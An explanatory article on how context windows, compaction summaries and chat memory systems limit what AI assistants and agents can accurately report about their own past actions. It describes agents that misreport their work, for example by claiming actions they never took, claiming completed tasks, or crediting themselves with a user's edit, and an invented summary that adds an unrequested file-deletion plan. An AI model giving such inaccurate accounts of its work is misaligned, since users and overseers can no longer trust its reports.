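# How memory and compression affect what AI systems can report about their own past

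## What a language model can draw on when asked about its past

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce more text, processing it in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, in which software runs a model in a loop and carries out the actions it specifies, such as reading a file or running a command. People often ask these systems about earlier work, such as whether an agent ran the tests or why it chose one fix over another. The reply is a self-report, a system's statement about what it did, said, knew or intended.

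A language model answers questions about its past from the text that the surrounding software supplies for that reply and from general knowledge acquired in training. It does not form memories during events, as a person does. The software may supply a full transcript of a session (the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results), a summary, a few saved notes or nothing. The model can write a confident reply in any of these cases.

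### Each reply starts from text

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a = f(p). The next call computes f(p′), where the new prompt p′ has to include anything from the first exchange that matters to the second. The function stays the same between calls because using a model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output.

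A language model's weights stay frozen during use, but its prompt contains the conversation so far. Products also keep profiles, documents and logs outside the model and insert parts of them into later prompts. The software that does this, called the scaffold, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its records. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects two opposite conclusions that some users draw from how chat assistants behave, that an assistant learns from every chat and that it remembers nothing and its continuity is a trick of the interface.

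Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, includes a short example conversation with two turns. The table adds a third, in which the user asks what the assistant said first.

| Request | What the model receives | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | The greeting "Hello, Claude" | 12 |
| Second | The greeting, the reply "Hello!" and a request to describe language models | 30 |
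| Third | Everything in the second request, the 309-token description that came back, and the new question | About 340, plus the new question |

The model can answer the third question correctly because "Hello!" appears near the top of the text it has just received. It has no other evidence that it wrote the word. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and in this example the developer typed the "Hello!". If the developer had typed "Good evening" instead, the model would have had equally good grounds for reporting that it said "Good evening".

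Some services do not require developers to resend the whole conversation with each request. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a beta feature introduced on 2 November 2026 keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so each later request carries only the new messages. OpenAI offers stored conversations and a parameter that links a request to an earlier response. These features change where the record is stored but do not give the model a memory of its own, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a linked chain as input.

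Agents follow the same pattern, with many calls to the model for each message from the user. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a request to fix a TypeError, a common programming error, in the file main.py. On the first call, the model receives its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the user's request, and it issues a command to read the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the model's input. On the second call, the model receives everything so far, writes that it sees the issue on line 42 and requests a patch. On the third, it receives all of this plus confirmation of the patch, and it issues a command to run the tests. Even within one short task, the model receives its own earlier actions as text supplied by someone else's code.

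That text must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in for one response. Both Anthropic and OpenAI count the response itself against the limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for its recent models. When a session outgrows the window, an agent replaces older parts with something shorter, which developers call compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often keep the full transcript in storage but stop sending it to the model. The model may therefore be answering questions about earlier work without the full transcript, even though it still exists.

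### What a self-report can rest on

Text in the context window is the best evidence a model has of its past. If the patch to main.py and its confirmation are both there, the model can quote them. But it can also miss them. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the amount of text grows. The text also doesn't prove where it came from, as the hand-typed greeting shows.

While processing that text, the model computes activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers have tested whether models can describe their own activations, but activations add nothing to the record of a past event, because the model computes them from that text. Providers often cache some activations to avoid recomputing them, but these match what the model would compute again from the same text.

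It might seem that a model could nonetheless hold on to an unspoken choice from one turn to the next. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. Each trial consisted of an instruction to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, an acknowledgement that the model had done so, and one question: is it i? The researchers put the question 200 times for each of the ten numbers, always in a fresh trial. If a model settles on a number before the question arrives and then answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1:

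P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was less than 0.05. The conversation contained a claim to have a number in mind, but the model then denied almost every number it could have been. A few totals were near 1, but this is weak evidence of a stored choice because the total could change greatly with the number of options. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones might do better, but the game shows that "I've thought of a number" can appear in a conversation when no number has been chosen.

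Stored memory, information that software saves outside a conversation and supplies in later ones, can preserve a fact for months, but it contains only what some process selected to save. How the model gets access to that information also varies. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, describes short notes that appear in full in every prompt and large collections that appear only as a count of entries, which the agent must search. In this toolkit, when an agent writes a new note, the database stores it immediately, but the note may not reach the model until the developer's code refreshes the prompt.

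An agent with the right tools can also gather evidence after it is asked a question by opening files and logs, which are records of events that software keeps outside the model. For example, it can read the current main.py to see whether a fix is in place, but it needs a version history or a log to find out who added the fix and when. The agent can also answer without checking any of these.

The remaining source is general knowledge from training. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) contrasts the large stock of facts and procedures in a model's weights with its lack of episodic memory, the memory of particular events. A model can know from training that coding agents usually edit a file when asked to fix an error in it, but not that a particular agent edited a particular file yesterday, because training ended before that session.

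### One question under four conditions

Suppose the session on main.py took place yesterday, and the user now asks, "Did you change that file yesterday?"

With the full transcript in its context window, the model can find the patch request and the confirmation, answer yes, and cite line 42. It still has to work out which file the user means. It also needs a date somewhere in the text to tell whether an hour or a month has passed.

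When a model works from a summary, its answer depends on what the summary kept. "Fixed the TypeError in main.py; tests still fail" supports a yes if the user asks whether the model changed the code. If the user then asks which line changed, the model must either say it doesn't know or guess. A summary that kept only the failing tests could lead the model to answer that it ran the tests and changed nothing. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this choice of what to keep in their Codex example, where the agent may keep the decision about the fix and lose the test results, or the reverse.

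Stored notes are usually about something other than the model's own past. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes on build commands, patterns it has noticed and mistakes to avoid. Anthropic states that Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first, into the context. One such note might be "run the tests after editing main.py". This is some evidence that main.py was edited, but a model can easily mistake it for a record of an edit.

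If a model is asked whether it changed a file and has no record of its edits, the accurate reply is that it cannot tell, or that it will check the file. But users seldom ask about a change unless they have some reason to think one occurred, so "Yes, I updated it to fix the error" sounds like a natural answer.

That sentence is fluent under all four conditions because a model writes by producing likely continuations of its input, which it can do without a record. A good record makes the true answer more probable. Without one, the model can still use general knowledge and the wording of the question to produce an answer with the same grammar, detail and apparent confidence.

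In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they have to report something that was never in the record. The models hosted Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After each turn, the researchers discarded the model's reasoning text, the working it writes before its answer. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fit the letters so far. A host with a real secret word would confirm the word it revealed and reject the others. The four models did this in 2 to 12 percent of games, with 50 games per model. Of two OpenAI open-weight models, the larger often confirmed plausible candidates, while the smaller tended to deny every candidate,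 including the word it had revealed in another branch.

The researchers also give a proof that this failure is unavoidable. If two words both fit the public text, the model receives the same text whichever is the secret, so its replies cannot be right for both. The proof does not cover a model that always arrives at the same word from the same opening, since that model would have nothing to store. The low scores suggest that these models did not work that way. When the researchers let the same models keep their reasoning text from turn to turn, consistency at Hangman rose to between 82 and 98 percent, which suggests that the missing record was the main cause.

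### Omission, alteration, invention and wrong provenance

A report on yesterday's session can go wrong in four ways. One is omission, which means leaving out something that happened, such as the patch. Some omissions are visible to the model. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, when the company's software clears old tool results to save space, it inserts placeholder text to mark the removal. A summary that skips the patch contains no such marker, so the model has no sign that anything is missing.

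An altered record keeps the event but changes a detail. For example, line 42 becomes line 24, or a patch the agent proposed becomes one it applied. *HaluMem* (2025), an evaluation of agents' memory systems, scores omissions (updates the system failed to make) separately from alterations (updates it made wrongly). It also includes version conflicts, in which stored memories contradict one another.

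Invention adds an event that did not happen. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, has one category for agents that claim an action missing from their session trace and another for agents that claim to have completed a task when the evidence shows they did not. If false, the claim "I ran the tests and they passed" could fall into either category, depending on whether the agent ran the tests.

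Provenance is where an item in the record came from: the user, a tool, the model or the software that wrote the summary. An account can describe every event correctly and still get the provenance wrong. If the user fixed main.py by hand and the agent reports the fix as its own, the answer is false even though the file did change. Such errors are more serious when they involve permission. A line such as "deleting the old files is fine" can give permission if the user wrote it, but not if it came from a web page that the agent had read.

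These faults may already be in the record when the model receives it, or the model may introduce them while answering from a sound record. Better storage can fix only the faults in the record. Those faults also tend to carry over into the model's answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that trust their memory without checking it and then act on outdated or fabricated entries.

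### What happened and why it happened

Anyone with the transcript can check the claim "I changed line 42." The claim "I changed line 42 because the variable could be empty" is much harder to verify. The reason concerns the computation that produced the patch request, and the visible transcript contains only the result of that computation.

A language model can report accurately what it did and still be unreliable about why. Its reasoning text is the closest thing to a written record of its reasons, and whether that text survives depends on the product. Anthropic keeps it in later turns by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and for its other recent models, but strips it on older ones. OpenAI returns it to developers in encrypted form, and some of its models can take reasoning from earlier turns as input again. If the text is gone, a model asked to explain a choice must infer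 its motive from its visible actions, much as an outside reader would. If the text remains, the model has more to go on, but the text may leave out whatever drove the choice.

Confabulation can involve a made-up motive or a made-up event. Neurologists and psychologists use the word when patients with memory disorders fill gaps in recall with false memories that they believe. An AI system confabulates about its own history when it gives a plausible account that no record supports, without intending to deceive. The models that confirmed secret words in Hangman fit this description.

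*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for wrong answers that persist however the prompt or sampling settings are changed. It hypothesizes that the model's memory of the relevant fact is absent or inaccessible in these cases. It uses a separate term, "semantic illusion", for errors a model makes despite having the information. The paper concerns factual questions, but the same distinction applies to a model's history. When a model describes a patch that doesn't exist, it may have no transcript to draw on, or it may have the transcript in view and fail to use it. Neither case is lying, which would require the model to have the true account and give a different one in order to mislead.

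## How agents compress a long session

An agent's transcript grows with every file it reads and every command it runs, and a few hours of work can produce more text than a model's context window holds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run averages several hundred thousand tokens on two tests of long autonomous work. When the transcript outgrows the window, the scaffold has to compact it, and the model's later reports about its work depend on what remains.

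### The agent loop

Tirmazi and colleagues set out the loop that most current agents share, using version 0.125.0 of Codex as their main example. The scaffold starts with a state that contains the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. When a user sends a message, the scaffold adds it to the state and then works through these steps:

1. Check that the state fits the context window, and compact it if it doesn't.
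2. Send the state to the model and add the model's response.
3. If the response requests tools, run them, add the results and go back to step 1.
4. If the response requests no tools, show it to the user and wait for the next message.

A single user message can lead to dozens of passes through the first three steps, so compaction can happen partway through a task while the user is away. In the main.py session, the large output of the test run triggers compaction before the model's next step.

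### From threshold to summary

Scaffolds usually start compaction before the window is full. Salle and colleagues give 90 to 95 percent of the window as the usual trigger, and Docker's own agent defaults to 90 percent. In one mode, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reserves part of the window and compacts when the session exceeds the rest. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the default trigger in the company's API was 150,000 tokens in May 2026, and developers could set it as low as 50,000. Starting early leaves room for the summarization request, which has to include the conversation, and limits the loss of accuracy that comes with long inputs.

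Once a session crosses the threshold, Codex sends the model the entire conversation with a fixed prompt to summarize it. Codex replaces the conversation with the summary and continues the loop. On the next call, the model receives a few paragraphs instead of the earlier messages, file contents and test results. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, follows the same procedure but has the model write a snapshot in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Anthropic's API can compact a conversation on the company's servers. It stores the summary in a "compaction block" and drops all messages before that block from later requests.

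Scaffolds differ in what they keep word for word. In Salle and colleagues' tests with the open-source coding agent OpenCode, the summary replaced the whole history, including the user's first message. OpenClaw keeps a configurable number of messages from the start and end of the session and summarizes the middle, as Min and Chen explain in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026). An opening instruction such as "ask before deleting" therefore stays in OpenClaw's context if the settings retain that message, but in the OpenCode tests it survived only if the summary repeated it.

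Each time the session reaches the threshold again, the scaffold compacts it again, and the model summarizes its previous summary along with the events since. With the threshold at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. By the twentieth summary, the model has rewritten its account of its first hour of work nineteen times.

At this step, OpenClaw prompts the model to prune stale, duplicate or superseded details from the earlier summary. This makes sense for an agent that has to finish a task, because a test failure no longer matters once the test passes. But someone who asks what went wrong along the way wants the superseded details.

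### An invented session before and after compaction

Suppose a scaffold compacts at 13,000 tokens, far below any realistic setting, and the following session has just reached 14,000.

| Part of the transcript | Content, shortened | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Stop report.py from emailing each invoice twice; ask before deleting anything | 60 |
| File read | The full text of report.py, which sends email at lines 18 and 31 | 3,000 |
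| Reasoning text | Line 31 also handles retries, so add a check there instead of removing it | 700 |
| Edit | A new check at line 31, with confirmation | 200 |
| Test run | 11 tests pass; the retry test times out | 5,000 |
| Two messages | The agent reports the timeout and mentions some old log files; the user replies that she has raised the time limit in config.py herself | 140 |
| Test run | All 12 tests pass | 4,900 |

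The scaffold requests a summary, and the model writes fewer than 100 tokens:

> The goal is to stop report.py from emailing each invoice twice. A check was added at line 31 of report.py, and the time limit in config.py was raised. All 12 tests pass. The decision was to keep the send call at line 31. The next step is to clear out the old log files.

The agent can carry on from this summary, and most of it is accurate. But if the user asks whether the agent changed config.py, it could answer yes based on the summary, although she made that change herself. If she asks whether any test failed, nothing in the summary shows that one did. The summary records that the agent kept line 31 but not why, so the agent would have to guess the reason. It also includes a plan to delete files that nobody asked the agent to delete, and omits the instruction to ask first.

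The next compaction will start from these four lines, without the user's message about config.py, so the model cannot correct the mistake unless it finds other evidence, such as a version history. A more careful summary could have kept all of this with thirty more words. Experiments show that models differ widely in how much they drop.

### The cost of going back to the full transcript

A scaffold could avoid building summaries on summaries by writing a fresh one from the full transcript for every query. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the price for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a summary of 100,000 tokens. Their example uses Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens:

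(0.8 × $10) + (0.1 × $50) = $8 + $5 = $13 per query

The model would also need about 26 minutes to write the summary, at about 65 output tokens per second. Prompt caching, a discount on text that the provider has recently processed, can reduce the $8 but not the $5.

A 100,000-token summary is very long. A 10,000-token summary would cost 50 cents to generate and take less than three minutes. But the model would still have to read all 800,000 tokens of history for every query, and that cost rises as the session grows. Most agents therefore continue from the compacted version.

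### Other ways to free space

Scaffolds can also shorten a session without writing a summary, and many combine several methods.

| Method | What the model stops receiving | What it still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Older messages, tool results and reasoning text | A newly written account |
| Clearing tool results | The output of older tool calls | The tool's name, the details of the call and a placeholder |
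| Dropping messages | Whole messages, often the oldest | The remaining messages, word for word |
| Removing reasoning text | The working behind earlier responses | The messages and tool calls |
| Saving the transcript to disk | The same material as with summarization | A summary and the location of the file |

Clearing tool results removes the bulkiest material first. In the version that Salle and colleagues ran in OpenCode, the scaffold keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaces older output with the words "[Old tool result content cleared]", but only if this frees at least 20,000 tokens. In the invoice session, the cleared transcript would still show that the model ran the tests twice. It would not include the original output of the first run, but it would include the model's message about the timeout. Claude Code tries steps of this kind that take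 less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, before it resorts to a summary.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a function that drops messages by a rule the developer chooses, such as oldest first. OpenAI's Assistants API had one setting that kept only the most recent messages and another that dropped messages from the middle. Dropping whole messages leaves the rest unchanged, so it cannot rewrite a user's edit as the agent's. It can still mislead by removing only part of an exchange, such as a permission but not its later withdrawal, or the reverse. LLMLingua, a research tool, deletes individual tokens that it rates as carrying little information, so the remaining sentences may not keep their original wording.

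Reasoning text can disappear at several points. Anthropic offers developers a rule that clears old reasoning before the prompt reaches Claude. In one of the OpenCode variants, the scaffold removes the reasoning just before the summarization request, so the model writing the summary can see what the agent did but not its reasoning. Ordinary summarization also removes reasoning, except for whatever the summary repeats.

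An agent may keep its recent turns word for word after compaction but lose the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction that the API starts at a token threshold and compaction that the developer's software requests. With threshold compaction, developers can reinsert recent turns, but on models that preserve reasoning between turns, they must remove the reasoning from those turns or let the API drop it. Requested compaction can keep the reasoning under certain conditions.

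Salle and colleagues had OpenCode save the full history, including tool outputs, to a file and put the file's location in the summary. The agent could then look up details the summary lacked, but only if it recognized that something was missing. When a summary reads well, the agent has little reason to look. In the invoice session, nothing about the line on config.py suggests that it needs checking.

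One model can do the work while another writes the summaries. Salle and colleagues also tested a variant in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the summaries for larger models, including two from OpenAI. An agent set up this way relies on another model's account when it describes its own past.

### What Claude Code restores

Claude Code adds material after compaction, so the model has more than the summary to work from. Anthropic's current documentation describes how Claude Code handles files, rules and skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of tasks. An older version from May 2026, *Explore the context window*, covers the rest.

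| Material | After compaction |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, saved notes and the project's main CLAUDE.md instruction file | Reload automatically |
| Files that Claude read or edited | Claude Code re-reads up to five, choosing the most recently modified; a file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path |
| Skills used in the session | Return up to a size limit; long ones lose their ends, and the oldest drop out first |
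| Rules for particular file paths, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | Do not reload at compaction; their content survives only through the summary |
| Full tool outputs and reasoning text | Do not return |

Path-specific rules enter the conversation when Claude accesses a matching file, so compaction treats them like the rest of the history, and they don't reload with the other instructions. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist into the project's main CLAUDE.md file.

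The re-read files show only how the code looks now. If Claude Code re-read config.py after the invoice session, the model would find the higher time limit there and could easily take it as confirmation that it made the change.

Users can also ask for a summary that favours a particular topic, for example by typing "/compact focus on the auth bug fix" in Claude Code. The model may then be able to describe the bug fix in detail but little of the other work from the same session.

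### Compaction that outsiders may be unable to read

A developer who stores an ordinary summary can compare it with the transcript, but this may not be possible when the model's provider does the compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to its testing software Inspect, describes "native" compaction, in which the provider compresses the conversation into a representation of its own. Inspect supports this for Claude 4.6 and for OpenAI models that use the company's Responses API. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that takes a full context window and returns a shorter one for the developer to use from then on.

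A provider-specific format can still contain readable text. Anthropic's May 2026 documentation describes its compaction block as containing a summary, and developers can replace the prompt that produces the summary. If a provider instead returns something that only its own models can interpret, users cannot check which facts were kept. They could question the model about the session, but its answers would be another self-report based on the same hidden text.

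### What the prompts ask for

In October 2026, Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. Twenty-one of the prompts contain instructions to include decisions or next steps in the summary, with 18 covering the decisions made and 17 the work that remains. Codex's prompt includes the line "What remains to be done (clear next steps)", and Gemini CLI's includes "The current plan and the IMMEDIATE next step".

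Their full list shows that 23 of the prompts request facts, meaning the observed state and results, and 20 request the user's goals or constraints. Six, including both versions in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit, request none of these specifically. Of the 18 that request decisions, nine, including Codex's, don't request the reasons. An agent working from a summary that omits the reasons may be able to report what it chose but have to guess why, as with line 31 of report.py.

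A model can copy a test result from the transcript, but when asked for next steps, it often has to work out what should happen, and it writes its conclusion into the same document as the facts. For this reason, Min and Chen describe each compaction as a reasoning step. In the invoice session, for example, the agent had only mentioned that the log files existed, but the summary included a plan to clear them out. After compaction, that plan looks as well established as the twelve passing tests.

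OpenClaw has one of the most detailed prompts in the survey. It requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates. The model must also preserve who sent a message if the transcript includes that information. No heading covers finished actions, but the model is instructed to record completed requests outside the list of pending ones.

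OpenClaw's software then edits and checks the result. It places the current task first among the pending requests, adds identifiers from recent messages that the model left out, and limits the summary to 16,000 characters. If a heading or identifier is missing, the software has the model try again. If that fails, it cancels the compaction and keeps the history. These checks cover the format and a few literal strings, so the line about config.py would pass because it has the correct file name, even though it gives the wrong author for the change.

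The survey leaves out Claude Code and the server-side compaction of OpenAI and Anthropic because, according to Min and Chen, the prompts for these systems are unpublished. But in May 2026, Anthropic's documentation included a default prompt for its server-side compaction. It calls for anything helpful for continuing the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." An older prompt in Anthropic's developer kit, for a feature since deprecated, also calls for any promises made to the user. Those promises matter for self-report because users often want to know what the system told them it would do.

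Anthropic describes what Claude Code's summary contains but does not give the prompt. The summary covers the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files with important code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks, and current work. Because the summary includes past errors, the model has something to draw on when a user asks what went wrong.

### What users and models learn about the replacement

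Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". Claude Code displays "Conversation compacted" but does not show the summary in the terminal at that point. A user who sees either message knows that the agent has lost something, but not whether it has lost a particular instruction, such as one about deleting files.

A model may get a notice before compaction. Anthropic's default prompt includes a warning that the history may be inaccessible later and that the summary will replace it. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect can warn it to save important content first.

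After compaction, the model may receive little explanation. In the OpenCode tests, it received its standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, adds a notice to the top of every summary. According to Min and Chen, the notice tells the model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

In the invoice session, that notice might stop the agent from treating the log-file plan as an order. It would not help with config.py, because a model can follow the notice exactly and still accept the summary's account of who changed the file. Min and Chen point out that after compaction an agent cannot tell which entries came from its tools and which the summarizing model inferred. A general notice at the top does not identify the source of each line.

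## How chat products store memories across conversations

Compaction shortens a session that is still running. When a user closes one chat and opens another, the model receives none of the earlier text unless the product supplies it. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all supply some. Each product inserts a standing profile, which is a set of facts about the user, into new conversations. It also searches past conversations when a question seems to require it.

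A profile mostly describes the user, while a search of past conversations can also return what the assistant wrote. If a user asks, "Which hotel did you recommend in May?", a profile line such as "prefers quiet hotels" can help the model recommend a hotel now, but it doesn't show which one the model recommended then. The model can answer if the search finds the right passage in the May conversation.

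### Profiles and searches

A profile takes up space in every prompt, so it has to be short. Some process must therefore choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask.

A search leaves that choice until the question arrives. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored text that resembles the question and adds it to the model's input. Many such systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. They convert the question q in the same way and score each passage p by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

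similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

A score near 1 means a close match. In the invented example below, each list has only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns travel and the second for how much it concerns staffing at work.

| Text | Numbers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "What are my Singapore plans?" | (3, 1) | |
| May: "I'm going to Singapore for work in July." | (4, 1) | 0.997 |
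| June: "They're sending Dana instead of me." | (1, 3) | 0.60 |

A search that returns only the best match finds the plan but misses the cancellation. The model would then describe the trip as still planned, and it could quote the user's words in support. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and real searches usually return several passages, so this miss is less likely in practice. But the model still receives only the passages that scored well, which don't show what the search left out.

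Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude searches past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, but does not explain how results are ranked. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can see whether Claude searched before answering.

### One remark under three designs

The user might make the May remark about Singapore in a chat about luggage. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT saves this kind of remark. The model calls a tool named "bio" with the text to store, such as "User is going to Singapore for work in July." The tool returns the message "model set context updated", and the app displays "Updated saved memory".

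In June, the user opens a new chat and asks what clothes to buy. The software adds the saved line to the model's input. The model can now recommend light clothes for the heat, although it has no access to the luggage chat in which the trip came up.

By August, the three designs give the model different evidence.

| Design | What the model receives in August | What that supports |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entry | "User is going to Singapore for work in July" | She has a trip planned, in a July that may be past or future |
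| Profile that software rewrites | "User went to Singapore in July 2026" | She went |
| Search of past chats | Her May message, with a link to the chat | In May, she planned to go |

The second row follows an example in *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest memory system. To keep memories current, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026." The rewrite is useful because ChatGPT can stop suggesting restaurants in Singapore. But a calendar can only show that July is over. If Dana went instead and the user never told ChatGPT, the rewrite would record a trip the user didn't take, and the model would later read that false statement as part of its record.

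The search result is less convenient because the model has to work out that the date has passed. But it preserves the user's wording, and she can open the chat to check it.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. The model wrote them only during a conversation and, according to OpenAI, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The company now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

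Saved entries also went out of date. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user at home in California asks which takeout restaurants are still open. ChatGPT uses an old memory and replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore, then suggests McDonald's delivery there. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, OpenAI also acknowledged that saved memories could contradict one another.

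OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its list of saved memories from 10 April 2025, according to a thread on the company's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). ChatGPT could draw on all past chats, but it didn't retain everything in them. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats and advises people to save anything it should always keep in mind.

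This update introduced the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reads the chat history and writes memories from it. OpenAI ran it alongside saved memories because it wasn't good enough to replace them. An answer from this period could therefore draw on two records that different processes had written at different times.

The third step, Dreaming V3, began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a broad summary that the system updates continually, unlike the older list of separate items. Some users can switch back to the list. OpenAI also says that serving dreaming to free users now takes about a fifth of the computing it once did, which allowed it to plan a wider release.

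OpenAI evaluates memory on three abilities: carrying useful facts into later chats, following preferences and staying current as time passes. It reports improvement on all three in its own tests. These abilities concern whether the next answer suits the user, so a system could do well on them without being able to say when it learned a fact or whether the user ever stated it.

One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a detail comes from a stored memory. The user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and OpenAI lists what ChatGPT already has from earlier travel planning: she enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. ChatGPT uses all of this in its reply and also tells her, "you dislike cramped solo seating". That detail may come from a memory that OpenAI didn't list, or the model may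 have inferred it from her preference for quiet dinners.

### Claude and Gemini

At first, Claude could recall past conversations only by searching them. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the feature was not persistent memory, would not build a user profile and would search only when the user asked. Anthropic later added a profile, a summary of the user's chats that it updated every 24 hours and supplied to each new conversation. Each project, a separate workspace within Claude, had its own summary. Some Enterprise customers still have this version.

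The current version replaces the daily summary with short files, each on one topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude adds to these files during a chat. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date. Cowork, a product in which users hand Claude longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud, so a fact Claude brings up in a chat may have come from a Cowork task.

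The redesign could affect what information Claude had available. Anthropic let users export their old memory until 9 September 2026 and told them to paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten in the migration.

Gemini's memory also began with past chats. In February 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced that Gemini would use relevant chats to answer questions about earlier discussions or summarize them. Users could separately save their own notes, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* introduced a setting for personalization from past chats, on by default. 9to5Google reported in March 2026 that Google had renamed the feature "Memory" and rolled it out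 widely.

Google has since let users connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini, under the name Personal Intelligence. Google's May 2026 privacy text lists "chat summaries and personalized insights" among the content Gemini generates. A personal detail in one of Gemini's answers may therefore have come from a chat, a saved note, an email or a conclusion Gemini drew from several of these.

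### What 80 users' stored memories contained

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues used ChatGPT records that 80 people had obtained this way and donated for research. They searched the records for confirmation messages from the bio tool, then traced each one back to the text ChatGPT had saved and the user message just before it.

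They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, covering 65 of the 80 people. Those conversations contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved about one entry for every eleven messages.

To count explicit requests, the researchers searched the preceding messages for terms such as "remember", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed such a request, and 25 people made at least one. The paper therefore reports that ChatGPT created 96 percent of the entries without being asked.

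A keyword search can miss requests that use other words. The terms listed in the paper are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so users may have requested a larger share of the entries than the search found. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about 80 percent of the entries without being asked.

One OpenAI help page describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI's main memory page also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Someone who has read only the first description could reasonably assume that the user requested every saved entry.

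The paper's second headline figure is that 84 percent of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. The measure behind it is the fraction of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text, averaged over entries:

overlap = (words in the entry that appear in the user's text) / (words in the entry)

If every word in the entry "User plans to visit Singapore" except "user" appears somewhere in the user's history, the overlap is 4/5, or 80 percent. The overlap would be the same if the user had been writing about her sister's plans.

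The result also depends heavily on how much text the researchers compared. Overlap averaged 47 percent with the latest message, 63 percent with the user's messages in that conversation and 70 percent once they added earlier memories from the same conversation. It reached 84 percent only with the full history, which included memories from other conversations. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. Part of the increase may also be due to chance, because a longer text contains more words to match.

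A more direct test had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each entry followed from the user's full history.

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user stated it, or the entry paraphrases what the user said | 77% |
| It follows logically from what the user said | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
| No support, or a contradiction | 4% |

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and agreed with the model about 94 percent of the time. On this evidence, most entries reflect what the user said, but nearly a quarter are partly inferred or lack clear support.

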